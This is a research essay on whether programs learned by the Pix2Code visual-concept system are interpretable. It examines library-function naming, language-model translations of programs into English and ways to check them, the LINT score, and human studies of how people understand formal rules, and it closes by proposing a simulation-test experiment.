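| Four colors written out | 3 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 248 |

By this measure the cryptic test is about twenty times easier. The formula also ignores names, so replacing every `last_name` with `s3` leaves all four counts the same, although participants in the FlashFill++ survey saw a difference.

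According to Lehmen and colleagues, studies have consistently found that complexity metrics are at best weakly related to how people respond to code, so there is little reason to trust such formulas. A metric reduces the code, the reader and the task to one number, even though readers of the same program can differ a great deal.

Lehmen's group instead had Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, predict people's answers in nine earlier studies of code comprehension. Its predictions were closer to the human answers than those of Llama 3.1, the model it was built from. Centaur may therefore be an alternative to metrics, though outperforming an untuned model is only weak evidence for this.

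The nine studies also show what better evidence would look like. In six of them, participants had to predict the output of a piece of code in at least some of the tasks, so the researchers could mark the answers right or wrong. The topics included indentation, confusing fragments of code, and variable names, though the study on names had only 14 participants. All nine used Java, JavaScript, C or a C-like pseudocode, so their results may not carry over to nested lambda expressions, which have a different layout and far fewer familiar landmarks.

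Another simple option is to limit depth. Wüst and colleagues limit Vision-Language Programs to four or six levels, which keeps any single condition shallow but restricts length only loosely. A check for one object takes two levels, `exists_object` and `get_objects`. A limit of four therefore leaves two levels for `and`, enough to combine four such checks, while a limit of six leaves four levels, enough for sixteen.

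A depth limit can also exclude the intended concept. Vision-Language Programs will then return a shallower rule that is easy to read but wrong. It will either fit the examples less well or fit them by accident.

### What a library function saves the reader

The functions that Pix2Code adds to its library during training can hide much of this nesting. Take the three from the CURI run described earlier:

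```
f0 = (λ (x y) (forall (λ (z) (eq? y (index x z)))))
f1 = (f0 5)
f8 = (f1 6)
```

`f0` works for any attribute, `f1` for any color and `f8` only for purple. The same run produced `f18`, defined as `(f1 0)`, for "all objects are gray".

There are therefore four ways to write "all objects are purple" for a scene `s`. The table leaves out brackets, λs and their inputs. The last column adds the symbols in every definition a newcomer has to look up.

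| Program | Symbols | Definitions to look up | Symbols to read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(forall (λ (z) (eq? 6 (index 5 z))) s)` | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| `(f0 5 6 s)` | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| `(f1 6 s)` | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| `(f8 s)` | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The shortest version takes the most work for someone reading a single program, because they must also read the definitions it uses. If the reader remembers the definitions, all four versions come to 14 symbols over two programs, and the library versions have fewer symbols to read from the third program on. After ten programs, the total is 70 symbols with everything written out, 46 with `f0` and 30 with `f8`.

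`f8` would save that much only if all ten of those programs included "all objects are purple", whereas `f0` is useful for any color, shape, size or material. Each training run also builds its own library, so `f8` may do something else in the next run, and a reader would have to learn the functions again.

Pix2Code's users do not currently get even this saving, because the output contains the full text of each library function instead of its name. The library helped the search find the program for "all objects are cyan", but it made the program's text longer. The published version has nine symbols, and a version simplified by hand has seven.

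The method for choosing library functions is not aimed at readers either. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, describe a system that, like DreamCoder, builds a library from its own solutions. It looks for the function f that minimizes

length of f + total length of all solutions rewritten with f.

This sum counts each definition only once for the whole collection, but someone who wants to understand a single concept still has to read all the definitions it uses.

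The functions that best compress a set of solutions may also differ from the chunks a person would find natural. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), which compares helper functions made by people and by models, cites earlier work in which DreamCoder-style learning only partly explained which building blocks people reused. To match people's behavior, the researchers in that earlier work had to add other preferences, such as saving physical effort.

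### Giving the functions names

A good name can make it unnecessary to look up a function's definition. If `f8` were called `all_purple`, a reader could understand `(all_purple s)` without opening the definition, except to check it. Grand and colleagues observe that deciphering DreamCoder's libraries can require both subject knowledge and familiarity with lambda calculus. They try to solve this with a step in their system called AutoDoc.

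AutoDoc takes the library's functions one at a time and gives a language model each function's code, its input and output types, and up to ten examples of solved tasks that use it. The model replies with a name and a short description. Later prompts include the names chosen so far, so new names can build on earlier ones. In a library for editing text, the model called one function `vowel_regex` and later used the idea of "not a vowel" to name a function that replaces consonants.

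To see whether names matter, Grand and colleagues had Codex write programs for new tasks, with and without a library. These are the average shares of tasks solved over three runs:

| Type of task | No library | Unnamed functions | Named and documented functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

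On text editing, Codex did much worse with a library of functions that had names like `fn_42`, and descriptive names recovered less than half of the loss. On questions about scenes, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Descriptive names made no difference on drawing tasks, which the researchers attribute to errors in the documentation.

The reader in this experiment was an early language model. Its trouble with unnamed functions makes it plausible that people would struggle too, but the solve rates do not measure human understanding. The full system, which added a conventional program search, solved more tasks than Codex alone in all three areas, so a library can be useful even when its names are imperfect.

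Some of the names are misleading. One drawing function draws a polygon with sides of twice the normal length, but it is described as doubling the length at every step, which would produce a spiral. AutoDoc's prompt allowed the model to return no name if it could not find a good one, but the model always gave one.

The library for questions about scenes, which uses the same kind of rendered objects as CURI, has subtler problems. The function `filter_by_material` takes a material and returns the objects made of it. The similarly named `filter_objects_by_material` takes no material and always returns the metal objects, which a reader would have no reason to expect from its name.

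Two other functions, `filter_by_color` and `filter_objects_by_color`, have identical descriptions as functions that return the objects of a given color, but their code differs. The first starts with an empty list and adds each object that has the right color. The second starts with the whole scene and, for each object in turn, replaces everything of the wrong color with that object.

When the scene contains an object of the right color, that object eventually replaces all the wrong ones. But if the program searches for red objects in a scene with only a blue cube and a green sphere, the first function returns an empty list. The second replaces both objects with the cube and then with the sphere, or the other way round. It returns an object that isn't red, while anyone who trusted the description would expect no objects.

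A name, like any post-hoc explanation, can misdescribe the code. This kind of error is hard to notice because the name and description are plausible and the function works on ordinary examples.

The more recent *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) reverses the order. To build a library, it prompts a language model to propose functions, each with a name, a one-sentence description and a reason users need it, and then to write the code. Each name therefore reflects the function's intended purpose instead of a guess about finished code, though the code may still not do what was intended.

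The same prompts include an instruction not to propose thin wrappers, which are functions that do little more than call another one. `f1`, `f8` and the function that returns metal objects are all thin wrappers around `f0`. Leaving them out would keep the library small and shorten the chain of look-ups. It would also rule out `all_purple`, which is trivial as code but easier to read than `(f0 5 6 s)`. Whether a wrapper helps depends mostly on whether its name is accurate.

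Pix2Code does not name its functions, but Wüst and colleagues suggest labeling them with descriptions during training. Those labels would need tests, and the useful tests are unusual cases that the training examples leave out. For example, a scene with no red objects exposes the faulty color filter, and an empty scene shows that `all_purple` returns true when there are no objects.

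## Translating programs into English with a language model

Even with well-named library functions, a user has to read code. Wüst and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving the whole program to a language model and asking for a one-sentence translation into English.

Their prompt first explains that each object in an image is a list of eight numbers, and gives the codes for size, color, shape and material. It then asks for a one-sentence description of the pattern that a lambda calculus program detects. Next, it gives two worked examples, which are the raw programs for "all spheres" and "all brown" with their translations. It ends with the raw program to translate, which in the published example is the one for "all objects are cyan".

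That example is easy because the cyan program applies the same test as the brown one with a different number, so a model could copy the sentence about brown objects and change the color. Neither worked example contains `and`, `or`, `exists` or `count`, and the prompt does not explain `index`, `#` or `$0`.

### Two models, seven programs

Wüst and colleagues tried GPT-4-turbo and a version of Google's Gemini on the seven programs from the paper's main table.

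| What the program tests | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All cyan | All objects are cyan in color. | All objects have the color cyan. |
| All cubes | All objects are cubes. | All objects have the shape cube. |
| All spheres, and all purple | All objects are spheres and all objects are purple. | All objects are spheres and purple. |
| All cubes, or all brown | All objects are either cubes or all objects are brown. | All objects are either cubes and made of rubber or are brown. |
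| All small, and at least one purple | All objects are small in size, and there is at least one purple object. | All objects are small and there exists a green object. |
| Exactly three gray | There are three objects that are gray. | All objects have size large. |
| At least three blue | There are more than two objects that are blue in color. | There are more than 2 objects with size large. |

GPT-4-turbo's sentences are broadly right. The intended concept for the last one was three blue objects plus another object of any kind. The program never checks for the extra object, and the sentence is particularly useful because it correctly leaves that object out. The sentence about cubes and brown objects is less clear. It starts as if each object could be either a cube or brown but doesn't continue that way, so the scope of "or" is uncertain. The sentence about gray objects omits the word "exactly".

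Gemini's sentences are wrong for the last four programs. In three of them, Gemini seems to have read a number in the wrong place. Blue and large share the code 1, and cube and rubber share the code 0. Purple is 6, but the program also contains a 5 for the position of the color, and 5 is the code for green. The other error, "All objects have size large", doesn't fit this explanation, but it resembles the worked example "All objects have the shape sphere", so Gemini may have copied that pattern.

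The Gemini table shows that switching language models can turn mostly correct translations into mostly wrong ones. Wüst and colleagues nevertheless cite it in the main text to support their claim that other models "can be used as well", and their appendix presents it as a comparison without mentioning the errors. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would make such mistakes.

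### The sentence is not the rule that runs

The English sentence plays no part in computing the label, so the program's guarantee does not cover it. Someone who reads only the sentence has to trust the language model's translation.

A wrong translation can make a correct program look faulty, as "There exists a green object" does, and a user might then change the program needlessly. It is worse if the translation states the intended concept but the program tests something else, because the user has no reason to look further. Good writing can hide such errors. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, cite an earlier study in which more than half of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. Readers still preferred ChatGPT's answers over a third of the time, partly because they were comprehensive and well written.

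Unlike most explanations of neural networks, though, this one comes with an exact rule to test it against.

### Checking a sentence

Take GPT-4-turbo's sentence "All objects are either cubes or all objects are brown."

The first check is to translate the English sentence back into a program. A model receives the sentence and the format of the scene descriptions, but not the original program, and writes a new program. Both programs are then run on many scenes to compare their outputs. Only the outputs matter, so the new program can be in any language. A mainstream language is probably safest, since *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) finds that models write the functional languages Haskell and OCaml less reliably than Java or Scala.

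Suppose the model takes the sentence to mean that each object is a cube or brown. In random scenes where all three shapes and eight colors are equally likely, an object passes that test with probability

1 − (2/3 × 7/8) = 5/12.

With five objects, the new program accepts (5/12)⁵ ≈ 1.26 percent of scenes, while the original accepts (1/3)⁵ + (1/8)⁵ ≈ 0.41 percent. The two programs agree on more than 99 percent of scenes, but both reject nearly all of those. Among the scenes that at least one program accepts, they agree on only a third. A comparison on 25 random scenes would find no difference about four times in five, so it should include many scenes that satisfy one rule or the other, such as scenes made up only of cubes and brown objects.

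A disagreement can come from either translation, because models also make mistakes when they turn a correct rule into code, as GPT-6-Sol sometimes did in the drawing task. Repeating the back-translation helps identify the cause. If the new programs split between two readings of the sentence, it is probably ambiguous.

Translating a program into English and back often loses details. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 Python methods from real projects and then rebuild them from the descriptions. Even when the prompt asked for precise descriptions, only 2 percent of the rebuilt methods behaved like the originals on every test. About two-thirds ran but behaved differently, and the rest crashed. One method adds a space to a comment unless the text begins with certain punctuation marks. The description omitted the marks, and the rebuilt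 method checked for different ones. These figures are a harsh measure of the descriptions, because the methods often depended on other code in their projects and the researchers were looking for rebuilt methods that differed from the originals. Still, a description of a visual program could omit a color code in much the same way.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a person will find the English useful or interpret it as the model does. "The number in position 6 is 0 for every object" would translate back perfectly but be useless to someone who wanted plain English. A model may interpret "three gray objects" as exactly three, which matches the program, while a person interprets it as at least three.

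The second check is to ask another model, preferably from a different developer, to translate the program without seeing the first model's sentence. For this program, it might write "Either every object is a cube, or every object is brown", which is clearer. The second model can also look for a scene on which the first model's sentence and the program give different results. The user can then run the program on that scene instead of trusting the second model's reading of the code.

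Some evidence suggests that models can judge explanations well. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines statements by coding agents. In that study, a human researcher checked a sample of an AI system's verdicts and agreed with 98 percent of those on explanations of how code works. However, two models can make the same mistake.

Another way to check a translation is to change the program and translate it again. Changing the code for brown to the code for red should change only one word of the sentence. If anything else changes, the translator may not have followed the code. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model that has proposed a bug fix must explain how to fix a transformed version of the same function.

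The third check uses scenes near the boundary of the rule, where changing one object can change the label. Someone who hasn't seen the code labels each scene using only the sentence, and the program then labels the same scenes.

| Scene | Program | If each object must be a cube or brown |
|---|---|---|
| Three red cubes | true | true |
| Two red cubes, one red sphere | false | false |
| Two red cubes, one brown sphere | false | true |
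| Three brown spheres | true | true |

The two readings differ only on the third scene. If the person labels that scene "true", the sentence has misled them, even if every model translated it back correctly.

### Scoring a program by its explanation

Translating a program into English and back can also test how easy the program is to understand. If it is easy to understand, a plain-language explanation should be enough to rebuild it. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) introduces the LINT score, short for "LLM-based interpretability", which applies this idea to programs that choose actions in a game.

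The method uses GPT-4 in three separate roles:

1. The *explainer* receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes an explanation for someone who doesn't program, without jargon or a line-by-line account.
2. The *verifier* checks the explanation for programming terms. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. The *reconstructor* receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes five new programs.

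The score for a set of n programs is

LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original program, π′ is the best of its five reconstructions, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The ban on jargon matters because the explainer could otherwise dictate the code, and even an incomprehensible program would get a high score.

Ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials all scored 1.0. Ten deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for obscure code, scored 0. Bashir and colleagues also tested 20 computer-generated strategies for MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, and added useless lines to make them harder to read.

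| Program compared with the original strategy | Same action chosen | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Another strategy from the set, chosen at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

The last row shows that a random strategy from this set already chooses the same action as the original 73 percent of the time, because the strategies resemble one another. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt strategies were no closer to the originals than a random one.

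The score falls when the code gets messier, as a measure of readability should. But no people took part in the experiment, and Bashir and colleagues write that user studies should remain the gold standard. The C tasks are also textbook problems, so once an explanation reveals the task, GPT-4 can write a solution from memory. Only the best of five reconstructions counts, so a vague explanation can score well if one guess is right.

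One published example shows how a bad explanation can pass the test. According to the explanation, units that can't train a worker "remain idle" as guards, but the program orders them to attack any enemy in range. The reconstructor wrote the attack command anyway, perhaps because it also had the description of the language. A person with only the explanation would have misunderstood the strategy.

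### How well do newer models explain code?

Pix2Code's raw programs are short and functional, and their variables have numbers instead of names. No study listed here tests current language models on translating such programs into English, but several test parts of the task.

Removing meaningful names from code worsens a language model's summaries most when the names reveal what the code is for. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' summaries of code before and after its names were replaced. On whole classes of Python code, GPT-4o's score fell from 87 to 59 out of 100. It recognized a Minesweeper game in the original, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line. On short solutions to programming puzzles, its score fell only from 73 to 70, and the other three models' scores changed by less than six points. Concept programs are more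 like the puzzle solutions, since they have little purpose beyond the steps themselves. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, so the scores are approximate.

Functional code without names was much harder in a stricter test. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, gave models 188 short Haskell functions and asked for the input and output types of each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90 to 56 percent when the researchers replaced the names of functions, variables and types, and no other model did better on the renamed version. A model can describe what a function does without working out its exact type, so these scores probably understate how well the models could explain the code.

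The same experiment also shows progress. On the renamed functions, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 38 percent and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 scored 53 percent. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its score from 30 to 51 percent. All of these models are now old too.

Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) had small models predict the output of short functions. The most accurate model scored 64 percent whether the names were original or uninformative, but 52 percent when they were misleading. A translator may therefore do better with meaningless names such as `$0` and `$1` than with a misnamed library function.

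The most recent figures come from *Between the Commits*, which covers long sessions with the coding agents Claude and Codex. About 10 percent of their explanations of how code works were inaccurate. Because a response can contain several statements, 23 percent of Claude's responses and 22 percent of Codex's contained at least one inaccurate part. Explaining a large codebase is much harder than translating a one-line program, so the error rate for Pix2Code's programs should be lower. But even a 1 percent error rate would mean nearly 60 wrong sentences for the roughly 5,800 programs that Pix2Code finds on CURI in an average run, and a user could not identify them from the sentences alone.

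## Testing whether people understand the program

A person can misread a correct program, just as a language model can mistranslate it. A simulation test measures how often this happens. People study a model or an explanation of it, then predict its output on new inputs. The test measures what Lipton calls simulatability.

To support their claim that Pix2Code's programs are interpretable, Wüst and colleagues present seven example programs and the language models' translations, but no tests with human participants. Their paper on Vision-Language Programs also calls the reasoning "explicit, interpretable, and systematic", but its main experiments measure accuracy on images. Two people rated the Bongard solver's English rules, but not its code.

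As of December 2026, human experiments on visual-concept programs are rare, if there are any. Some recent studies have tested people on visual concepts that neural networks found. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people answer 18 questions each, such as which of five images did not belong with the others. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) started with 21 participants, who had to work out what two features of a vision model respond to and then predict the responses. Neither study involved programs, so evidence on how well people read formal rules has to come from robotics and logic programming.

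### Judging what a rule allows

Some robotics researchers write rules for robots in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time. F[0,20] before a condition means the condition must hold at some point between steps 0 and 20, while G[0,20] means it must hold throughout. Papers often call such rules interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can use them to check a robot's behavior.

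Each participant saw the map for a game of capture the flag and a rule that the blue team's plans had to obey, and had to decide whether the rule guarantees a win. Blue wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. For example, the invented rule "reach the flag by step 20 and be home at step 40" doesn't guarantee a win. It doesn't mention the red players, so a robot could obey it and still walk into one.

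Sixty-two adults judged 30 cases each. They chose among three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, no plan can obey the rule, or some plan that obeys it loses. On average they got 45 percent right. Random guessing would have averaged 33 percent, and always choosing the first answer would have averaged 50 percent, because half of the rules guaranteed a win.

The participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all possible plans. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident even when they were wrong.

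Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as decision trees, and some as English text. They tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The text put every symbol into words and indented the nested parts, so it resembles the readable version of a Pix2Code program more than a one-sentence translation. Complexity had no significant effect either, though accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer and more deeply nested.

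Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim temporal logic is interpretable. Of the 25 they found, three cited research on people to support the claim, and none tested it with human participants.

In *STL*, a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by making people work with the rules. Before approving a rule, some participants had to draw three routes that obeyed it and won. To reject a rule, they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. One group also received automatic feedback on whether each route obeyed the rule.

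| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall accuracy of 65 percent does not show an improvement over the earlier 45 percent, because the new study offered only two answers, so guessing gives 50 percent, and the researchers excluded eight people who gave up. The differences between the groups were not significant, but with only about 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gains of roughly 15 points or more, so drawing routes may still help a little. The bias toward approval did not clearly recur.

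Without feedback, 34 percent of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to follow, which means that many participants had misunderstood the rule or lost track of part of it. One participant had a good strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rule would allow it. A reader of a visual program can do the same by looking for a scene that the program accepts but the intended concept excludes.

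### Learning a concept from a machine's rule

Results are more encouraging when people only have to apply a rule. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard he called *ultra-strong machine learning*. A system meets it if people who study what the system has learned perform better than people who study only the training examples.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested this with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. The rules are in Prolog, a programming language. One of them looks like this:

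```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

It means that X is a `p` of Y if X is a `p1` of some Z that is a `p1` of Y. If `p1` means "parent", then `p` means "grandparent".

The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem about chemical reactions and gave it to 43 students who knew Prolog. Half of them first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The others in that group scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading the rules the system had learned, they scored 5.24 on a similar test. The other half read the rules at the start and scored 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

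*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still cites this as the first experimental demonstration of Michie's standard, but the size of the gain is open to question. Five of the seven questions were about whether a relation held, so guessing on those alone would give about 2.5 points if each had two possible answers. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students declined to answer or applied a wrong rule. No group took the test twice without seeing the rules, so practice may have contributed to the gain. But students without that practice still scored 4.33, so the rules probably account for most of the improvement.

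An earlier experiment in the same paper tested what makes a rule easier to understand. Seventy-eight students answered questions about four family relations. Some saw the names "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw `q1` and `q2`. Meaningful names helped. Helper rules, which correspond to Pix2Code's library functions, helped less than expected. Defining "parent" separately cuts the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but even for that relation the benefit was only marginally significant. It appeared only when the names were meaningless and the students had not yet tried to name the relation.

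Students who could name a relation also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", which is defined in terms of itself, those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking students to name the relation first did not improve their answers, so this does not show that finding a name causes understanding.

In a more recent study, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models wrote the explanations. The study compared people who learned by themselves with people who received an explanation of a learned logic program, written either by a language model or, in a short form, by an expert. It concludes that the language models' explanations are not yet good enough to teach people the strategy in question. So a fluent translation of a program may still not teach the rule.

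### When an explanation does harm

Reading a machine's rule can also leave people worse off. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a disguised version of noughts and crosses so that participants couldn't rely on strategies they already knew. Players claim territories on three islands and win by controlling a whole island or three copies of the same resource.

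A logic-learning system produced rules for winning, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. One group of online participants studied example moves with these explanations, while another saw similar positions and was told which moves were right, without explanations. The analysis covered 29 people in each group, all with middling initial scores.

| Positions that can be won in | Effect of the explanations |
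|---|---|
| One move | No significant difference |
| Two moves | Better than learning without them |
| Three moves | Worse performance after the explanations than before |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a *cognitive window*, a range of complexity within which a rule can help people. It has two limits. One concerns learning the rule. They assume that people search through possible rules, and that an explanation does harm when there are too many to search. If a rule has n clauses, its language has p predicates, and there are m templates for clauses with at most j conditions each, the number of possible rules is

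mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

The game has four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per clause, so the formula gives 32ⁿ possible rules with n clauses. That is 1,024 rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could manage about two clauses and a group of students about four.

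The other limit is that an explanation helps only if following it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The learned rule for winning in one move amounts to looking for a winning move, which is all a player would have to do without the rule.

The window is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers estimated its limits from the same experiment they are supposed to explain. Only 13 students took part, and describing a strategy in writing is harder than following one. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect of explanations. The harm in three-move positions is therefore better established than the limits of two and four clauses.

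The order in which people learn things may matter more than whether they get an explanation. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to sort fruits by weight using a balance. Among the 79 participants analysed, those who first learned to merge two sorted rows were better at sorting than those who learned to sort first. Explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules had no significant effect on scores for either task. By analogy, someone new to visual programs might do better to start with "all objects are cyan" than with a rule that has two conditions, though nobody in this experiment read such programs.

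### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

People may also predict a model's output well without noticing when that output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any differences in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

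In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed most accurately, but they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. Participants who saw all eight facts and their weights guessed least accurately, so showing people more of a model does not always help them predict its output.

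The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than those who couldn't.

The effect depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the groups did not differ significantly. In the fourth, the original effect returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

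### Do these results apply to one-line programs?

None of these participants read lambda expressions about colored objects, and there are good reasons to expect such programs to be easier to understand. The short program for "all objects are cyan" has seven symbols, and the one for "all objects are small and there exists a purple object" has fifteen. The rules in the study by Siu and colleagues had 17 to 49 symbols, though these may have been counted differently. Colors and shapes are also easier to picture than events spread over forty steps, and a one-line program has much less to distract the reader than a formula with eight weights.

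The task can also be easier, because a reader labeling a scene only has to apply the program to the objects in it. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people judged whether a single sequence of events obeyed a rule in a related logic. These people did better than those who had to consider every possible plan, although they also had training in the logic and only two answers to choose from. Muggleton's students, who applied a learned rule to specific cases, also did well.

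Checking whether a program expresses the intended concept is a different task. The reader has to decide whether the program and the concept disagree on *any* scene, much as Siu's participants had to decide whether any permitted plan could lose. A bias toward approval would be a serious problem. Someone who expects "each object is a cube or brown" may see `or`, a cube and the color brown in a program and accept it, even though it means "all objects are cubes or all objects are brown".

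The program's format also matters. Pix2Code's raw output has numbered variables and integer codes. Muggleton's students found meaningful names helpful even though they already knew the language. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes inspecting a synthesized program as a potential "significant hurdle" for users without programming expertise. The preference survey for FlashFill++ and the research on how programmers read code also give reasons to expect names to help, but neither tested programs like Pix2Code's.

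The programs that are easiest to read may also be the ones people need least. Most people could probably work out "all objects are cyan" from five pictures of cyan objects, so they would learn little from the program. The RelKP pattern with three pairs of objects is much harder to spot, so reading its program could be more useful. But the formula has six variables and 21 conditions, which may be more than most readers can follow.

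Together, the studies suggest that people would label individual scenes fairly well with a short, named program, do worse with the raw version, and do worst at noticing that a program has the wrong rule. A fairly small experiment could test this prediction.

### A test for visual-concept programs

The experiment needs four groups. One reads the raw programs, another reads versions with names and words, and a third reads one-sentence English translations. The fourth sees only the 25 support images and is needed to tell whether reading a program is better than looking at the examples it came from. Each participant stays in one group, because reading the English version of a rule would affect how well they understand the raw one.

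Some of the programs should express rules that nobody intended, because Pix2Code often finds such rules and because participants can guess the meaning of a familiar concept from a word or two. The researchers also need to check the English sentences against the programs beforehand. Otherwise, a participant who correctly follows a wrong sentence will seem to have misunderstood the rule.

All groups should see the test scenes as pictures with correct descriptions, so that errors by the perception module don't affect the results. The groups that read programs also need a short lesson, a table of codes if the program contains numbers, and a few practice questions. Recording each person's programming experience and their confidence in each answer would also be useful.

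**Forward prediction.** Participants decide whether the program will return true or false for a new scene. The choice of scenes largely determines what the test can show. For example, a participant might misread the program for "all objects are cubes or all objects are brown" as "each object is a cube or brown". The two rules give the same answer on nearly all random scenes. If the test uses ten random five-object scenes that the program rejects, there is a 92 percent chance that the misreading also rejects all ten. The misreading accepts every scene that the program accepts, so this participant would usually get a perfect score.

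A better set includes many scenes on which the two rules disagree:

| Type of scene | Number | Program | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cubes, but not all brown | 5 | true | true |
| All brown, but not all cubes | 5 | true | true |
| Each object is a cube or brown, but they are neither all cubes nor all brown | 8 | false | true |
| At least one object is neither a cube nor brown | 2 | false | false |

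The participant with the misreading now gets 12 out of 20. The set also has ten scenes for each answer, so nobody can do well by always answering "false".

On 20 balanced scenes, a person who guesses has a probability of

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2%

of getting 15 or more right. The numbers on top are the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 correct answers, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible answer sheets. A score of 15 is therefore good evidence that one particular person is not guessing. Among 50 people who all guess, however, about one will reach 15 by luck.

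A score of 15 is weak evidence that a person understands the program. Someone who overlooks the second half of the rule and reads it as "all objects are cubes" will wrongly reject the five all-brown scenes and get the other 15 right. The pattern of errors is more useful than the total. The participant who scored 12 because of the misreading got all eight scenes in the third row wrong, which a guesser has a 0.4 percent chance of doing.

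**Counterfactual prediction.** Participants see a scene and the program's answer, then predict whether a given change would reverse that answer. For example, the program returns true for three red cubes. If one becomes a brown cube, the answer stays true because all three are still cubes. If it becomes a brown sphere instead, the answer changes to false, but someone with the misreading would expect it to stay true. These questions are harder to get right just by judging whether a scene looks like a typical example. Half of the changes should reverse the answer, so that always saying "no change" scores no better than guessing.

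**Fault detection.** Participants see a program and a description of its intended concept, and decide whether the two match. Half of the pairs should be mismatched. For example, Pix2Code's program for "three blue objects and one more object of any kind" never checks for the extra object. A participant who reports a fault should also describe a scene that exposes it, such as one with only three blue objects. Running the program on that scene shows whether the participant is right about the program's answer.

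Studies need to report results for matching and mismatching pairs separately, because overall accuracy can hide a failure to spot mismatches. Suppose someone judges ten pairs of each kind and approves all the matching pairs and seven of the mismatching ones. That person has judged 13 of 20 pairs correctly, or 65 percent, but has caught only three of the ten mismatches.

A second kind of fault lies in the scene description. The picture might show a purple cube that the description lists as cyan, so a correct program gives the wrong answer. Participants have to decide whether the answer is right for the picture. The apartment experiments suggest that people who are busy following the program may not look closely at the picture. To test this, the researchers could ask half of each group to label the picture before seeing the program and the description.

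The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s percentage points and each group has n people, the study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between two groups of

2.8 × s × √(2/n).

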